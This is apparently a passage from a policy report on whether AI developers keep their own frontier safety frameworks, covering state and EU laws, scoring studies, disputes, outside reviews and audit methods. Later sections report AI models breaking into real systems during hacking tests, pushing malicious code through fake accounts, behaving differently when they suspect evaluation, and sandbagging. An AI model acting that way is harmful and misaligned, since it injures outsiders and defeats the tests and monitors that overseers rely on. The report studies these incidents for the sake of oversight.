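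Developers have both loosened and tightened their security requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard had to stop. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its standard to cover insiders, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which welcomes the change but calls the governance section thin. Google DeepMind (2025) said its previous revision was meant to match its precautions to the severity of each risk.

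### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds and safeguards, but does not specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

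New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking an antitrust commitment.

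Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the same time, will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state does this. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will be in the same position as PwC was at Facebook, and a company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a precise framework.

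The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce certain serious risks, and they can show that they do so by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, which must meet the code's criteria.

| Law | Must the developer publish a framework and follow it? | Does anyone judge the content? |
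|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, beyond a list of subjects to cover |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | No, beyond a similar list |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Not directly |
| EU code of practice | It must follow one and submit it to the AI Office | Yes, the AI Office, using the code's criteria |

The EU's approach has already had a visible effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last is close to the risk OpenAI had stopped tracking in its voluntary framework a year earlier.

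Using a separate document for legal compliance can also limit what a state can enforce. OpenAI (2026) explains that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements, and that its compliance document applies only the relevant parts. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents and describes its main policy as voluntary. If a state can enforce only the compliance document, a developer can put its more ambitious promises in its main policy and break them without a fine. But if developers risked a fine for breaking any promise, they might make fewer promises.

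Developers also help to write the laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI policy, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill might be no better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed something more demanding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: compulsory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

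### How much do the frameworks commit developers to?

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

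The companies could do much better by adopting what others already do. A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%. The gap between this combined framework and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

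Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause doesn't break its promise by carrying on, so a regulator would find little in such a framework to enforce.

But the scores only measure documents, so a careful company with a brief framework could score lower than a careless one that copied an excellent framework. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for making a commitment, without judging its quality, and acknowledge that scoring involves opinion. They also note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and the current version of Google DeepMind's.

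The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It noted that most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary and that there was little evidence of how well it worked in practice.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether their behaviour matched pledges they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. They may still have had security measures, because the researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

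### Alleged breaches, and the replies

Anthropic itself reported some of the best-documented failures. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four from the policy's first year. It finished one set of tests three days late, changed another set without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and did not design one group of tests to show the required safety margin. It judged the danger minimal in every case.

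These are small lapses, and few companies publish such a list. Anthropic's response is more revealing, because in three of the four cases it responded partly by changing the rule it had broken. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, rewrote the ambiguous clause and changed the rule on safety margins. Each change has a sensible explanation, for example that rushing tests makes them worse.

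A more serious failure involved Anthropic's promise to protect its models with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed a gap in this protection that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its earlier assessment of the risk. The requirement to publish regular reports helped the public learn of the gap but had not prevented it.

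In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version counts as a release, which the developer had been free to decide.

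In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that can also work on their own for long periods. Apple made a similar argument about the word "prohibit". SB 53 leaves it unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so a developer may benefit from its own loose drafting.

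People also dispute whether OpenAI still has the staff its framework depends on. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because a company can move people to other departments and still say the work continues.

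### When a framework changed what a developer did

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy required stronger safeguards in that case, and Anthropic applied them before releasing the model. But eight days before the release, it had changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few people hardly affected the risk. That may be true, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic first had to meet it.

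Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk, the second-highest level, and released it with extra protection. By then hacking was becoming the more urgent concern. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that the score of OpenAI's best model on one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began preparing for every new model as though it might reach High for cybersecurity risk.

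The largest effect so far came with Astra, a model OpenAI was developing in summer 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating, the first for any of its models, on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release.

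Meanwhile, OpenAI had stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted partly because of the framework and partly in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But as a direct result of the rating, it required its strictest security for work on Astra and began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, not only during training and tests.

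OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a significant number of Astra projects stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. OpenAI's willingness to accept these burdens suggests that it took its framework seriously. The episode also exposed a gap in its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training in which models used tools. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework.

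Anthropic has reported smaller successes on its published safety goals. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting around its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had fixed the date and the standard in advance, so the public could have seen a failure.

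### Reviewers who can disagree

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for a review of the August 2026 report anyway but did not.

METR reviewed part of the report all the same, with access to a private version and other confidential data. It had already reviewed the same part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its review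 and published both versions so that readers could compare them (METR, 2026).

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the danger from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold on 8 July, one week before the date its report covered. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI is making up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. Anthropic's reason is sound, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that speeds up further progress, but the company made the change while its models were close to the threshold.

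These reviews are much better than PwC's assessments of Facebook, because METR tested whether the evidence supported the conclusion and published its doubts. Anthropic could still remove confidential information from the text, although METR could say when it had done so. The November review also appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and Anthropic released a more capable model four days later.

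On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the danger threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The rule on compulsory outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic can say that its research has reached that point without yet triggering the rule.

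Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that its next model would arrive in January, six weeks late, and that more than 100 employees would move to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Journalists disagreed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases.

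The policy does not seem to have required the delay. Anthropic has close competitors, and it has not claimed that all of them have contained the risk, so neither of its two commitments to wait clearly applied. The delay reflects well on the company's intentions but less well on the policy, because Anthropic could just as freely have decided not to wait. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors may object to caution less than developers fear. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

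## What does this record predict for AI safety frameworks?

The competition and privacy cases suggest five predictions about how AI developers will treat the frameworks they write for themselves. The cases are few, and a safety framework is very different from a choice screen, so the table pairs each prediction with evidence that would count against it.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
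| When the purpose of a promise costs revenue, developers satisfy its wording first | In close cases, developers usually choose the costlier reading even though the wording allows a cheaper one |
| The measures developers choose make their safeguards look better than they are | Outsiders who repeat the measurements find that developers understate their safety as often as they overstate it |
| Lapses go unnoticed unless outsiders have access | Developers that let outsiders in take as long to discover lapses as those that don't |
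| Designs improve from one round to the next if a regulator can reject them | Frameworks that a regulator sends back improve no more than those nobody can reject |
| Developers carry out most of their binding promises | An audit of randomly chosen promises finds that developers broke many of them |

### The evidence so far

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing work on a model gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially (2025). Consistent with this argument, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

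OpenAI's behaviour in summer 2026 fits less well. In the compliance document it published that May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no tiers for any of three releases between June and September. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It also said its approach was still based on its Preparedness Framework, but that framework does not assess loss of control.

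If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the wording of its own document in the same months that it paused expensive training for safety reasons. Apple did roughly the opposite with its app store links, following the wording of its obligation more closely than the purpose. Publishing a tier takes little work, but a high tier would have committed OpenAI to particular precautions, so publishing one may have been a bigger burden than it appears.

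Some evidence suggests that developers describe their own conduct too favourably. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that account, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

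Anthropic corrected the mistake itself, and its reports are not always favourable to it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though the report needed more analysis in places. Nobody has yet counted how often developers' errors favour them.

The same investigation shows how giving outsiders access can expose lapses. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did, but missed a batch. It found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But it had found the first three incidents without METR, and announced them nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape by its own models, which suggests that a competitor's embarrassment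 can also make a company search more carefully.

It is too early to say whether a regulator's power to reject frameworks improves them. Safeguards have improved without that power. The UK government reports that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI works with developers but cannot reject their models. Perhaps skilled outside testing is enough to improve safeguards, or perhaps the developers would have improved them anyway.

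There is also little evidence yet on binding promises, because the laws are new. By one count, companies kept a little over half of their voluntary pledges to the White House. The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI committed at least three violations of SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low minimum standard. Developers could therefore keep most of their binding promises by promising little.

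California opened its investigation of OpenAI only in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Midas Project had made its first complaint seven months earlier, so the accident seems to have prompted the state to act more than the dispute over wording did. The state sued in November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the case also concerns deceptive safety claims. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

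### Why developers might behave better than app stores

AI developers and their employees have a reason to care about the purpose of their safety frameworks, because they could lose a great deal in an accident. Apple and Google mostly lacked such a reason to care about the purpose of the rules they had to follow. Apple, for example, lost nothing when a customer gave up on a link to another company's website.

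But a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn $1 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million and the release looks profitable to it.

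The hacking incidents also hurt outsiders. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Most developers also wrote their frameworks before anyone had found them at fault, whereas Apple and Google designed many of their remedies after losing a case. A company may be more inclined to keep a promise it volunteered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these voluntary frameworks differ in how much they promise, for example in whether a developer would delete a dangerous model or only pause its work.

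This difference is shrinking. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have drawn on the frameworks, and a company revising its framework now knows that a state could fine it for breaking the new text. However, Duball reported in October 2026 that companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump.

Safety can also help sales. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants one that won't delete them. Most customers gain much less from protections against biological weapons, and some are worse off if those protections block legitimate research. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability more than protection against the rare disasters that most frameworks address.

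### Why AI is harder to regulate

In the competition cases, regulators relied heavily on competitors, who had lost money, understood the business and were eager to complain. A victim of an AI accident, by contrast, may not know what happened. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records, then notified the affected organisations.

Employees are probably the best substitute for an injured competitor. They can see more than a competitor could, but speaking up is riskier for them. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report safety risks, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and entitles successful whistleblowers to their legal fees.

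Regulators can order a new choice screen when the first one fails, but they may be unable to undo the damage from an AI disaster. And because disasters are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer whose practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer ten times safer has a 99% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe at either developer, a regulator would struggle to tell which was safer.

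In a competition case, a regulator can measure market share or count how many people switched to another product. AI safety has no equivalent figure, so a regulator has to judge a developer on things it can measure before any disaster, such as what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail under attack, and how quickly the developer notices a problem.

### Should developers plan their own safety?

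Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning rules suit varied firms whose results are hard to measure. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends that argument to AI. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, which only work along a known road. They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for such rules, so regulators should make firms keep it on a leash by identifying how their systems could fail, acting on what they find, and continuing to monitor them. Fixed rules could still cover well-understood dangers, for example by specifying how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about self-harm.

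Coglianese and Crum write about AI in general, from cancer screening to delivery robots. Their argument about variety is weaker for frontier frameworks, since only about a dozen companies have written them and most cover the same few dangers. Their argument about measurement is stronger, because nobody can run a standard test for whether a company would prevent a catastrophe.

They also warn that firms may "go through the motions", and conclude that someone will have to audit them. For systems with a bad record, they suggest that the regulator might have to approve the firm's plan. SB 53 requires neither audits nor approval, so it omits the part of their proposal meant to ensure that firms plan in good faith.

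Other researchers doubt that outsiders can currently judge these plans at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers reveal so little about their testing and management that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify their safety claims. If so, requiring developers to publish a plan lets the public read it but not check it. The paper calls for much more documentation and transparency, which would make planning duties easier to enforce.

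*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to checks by a private body that they meet a heightened standard of care, in return for protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. This would give developers a financial reason to accept scrutiny. But if they could choose between several such bodies, the most lenient might attract the most developers. The protection would also remove one way for people harmed by misuse to seek compensation.

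### How to test a framework

A regulator can't tell whether a framework works from the document alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices.

Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests and add new tasks, in case the developer has tuned the model to the old ones. They need to run each test many times, because a model may misbehave in only some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a hacking exercise at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If a model does this in 21% of runs, a tester who tries only ten runs has about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

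The exercise also showed that outside tests can cause accidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in these tests.

A developer's tests can miss some of what a model can do, because the score depends partly on the testers' skill. Better instructions and tools can help the same model do more. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer's staff get it to complete 40%, but outside experts with the same time and computing power get it to complete 55%. Only the experts' score would trigger the stronger safeguards. Measured over several models, the gap between the two scores would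 also show how large a safety margin the developer should leave.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting it.

A regulator could plant faults, as Braithwaite's quality manager did with the understrength samples, and count how many the developer catches. It could put a false test result in a safety file, or add invented records of a model misbehaving to the logs the developer monitors.

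Suppose it plants 30 faults and the developer catches them all. That is a good result, but it does not prove that the developer catches everything. If the developer misses a share *m* of faults at random, the chance that it catches all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰:

| True miss rate | Chance of catching all 30 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

To find the highest miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, the regulator sets this chance to 5% and solves for *m*:

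1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Even if the developer catches all 30 faults, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. When every fault is caught, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of faults, so showing the regulator that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 faults, all caught. If the developer misses one of the 30, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. AISI estimated how much cheating a monitor of AI models missed by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand. This is a sensible check, but people may be more likely to find obvious cases, and the monitor may miss more of the subtle ones.

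Anthropic tested its monitors on the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A regulator that tested that monitor only with crude planted faults could have given it a perfect score.

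An auditor can trace the decision to release a single model from the first test results to the final signature. The auditor would ask who judged that the model was below a danger threshold, what evidence they had, whether anyone objected, and whether the company had recently changed the threshold. This takes less work than auditing a whole company and shows how the framework operates when a launch depends on it.

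METR did part of this in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR received an unredacted draft of an internal review and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm certain assumptions, but could not publish the answers. Anthropic says that METR and an internal team both agreed with its risk assessment, though they doubted some of the argument and evidence.

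Anthropic agreed to that review. A regulator should choose which decision is reviewed, preferably a close call, because a developer is likely to pick one it can easily defend.

**Comparing incident reports.** SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that searches less for incidents will have fewer to report.

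A second search can show how much the first one missed. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents, and outside investigators who search the same records find ten, six of which the developer had reported. The developer therefore found 60% of the incidents the outsiders found. If it found 60% of all incidents, there were about 20 in total:

12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

Together, the two searches found 16 different incidents, so about four remain undiscovered if the searches are independent. If both mostly catch conspicuous incidents, more than that remain.

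Comparing two accounts of the same incident can also show where the explanation is uncertain. Anthropic and AISI both investigated Claude Mythos 5's behavior in the UK exercise and published their findings on the same day in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models had detected the test.

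### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in a UK government pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI warns more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

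A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. Anthropic tried to measure how often such awareness affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices by looking for signs of this inside the model. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

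The effect could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and causes no harm in those runs. In the other 4%, it causes harm a quarter of the time. In 1,000 test runs it will cause harm about ten times, so the tester will report a rate of 1%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be 25%.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model that treats every setting as simulated may take more risks. Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models caused harm only after stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying their results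 to the real world.

A model's claim that it thought everything was simulated is a weak excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

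Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the cars kept passing. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The scheme became public in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on the road.

Volkswagen intended to cheat, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which makes the problem harder to fix. Regulators could punish Volkswagen and make it change the software, but an AI developer may not know why its model behaves differently in tests, and has no single piece of code to remove. If regulators treated all such differences as fraud, honest developers would also have a reason not to look for them.

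Regulators can do the equivalent of a road test by examining what models do in real work, with protection for users' private data. They can also give a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves much better when the signs are obvious, regulators should be wary of its good results in other tests. Identical behaviour is reassuring, unless the model recognised both as tests.
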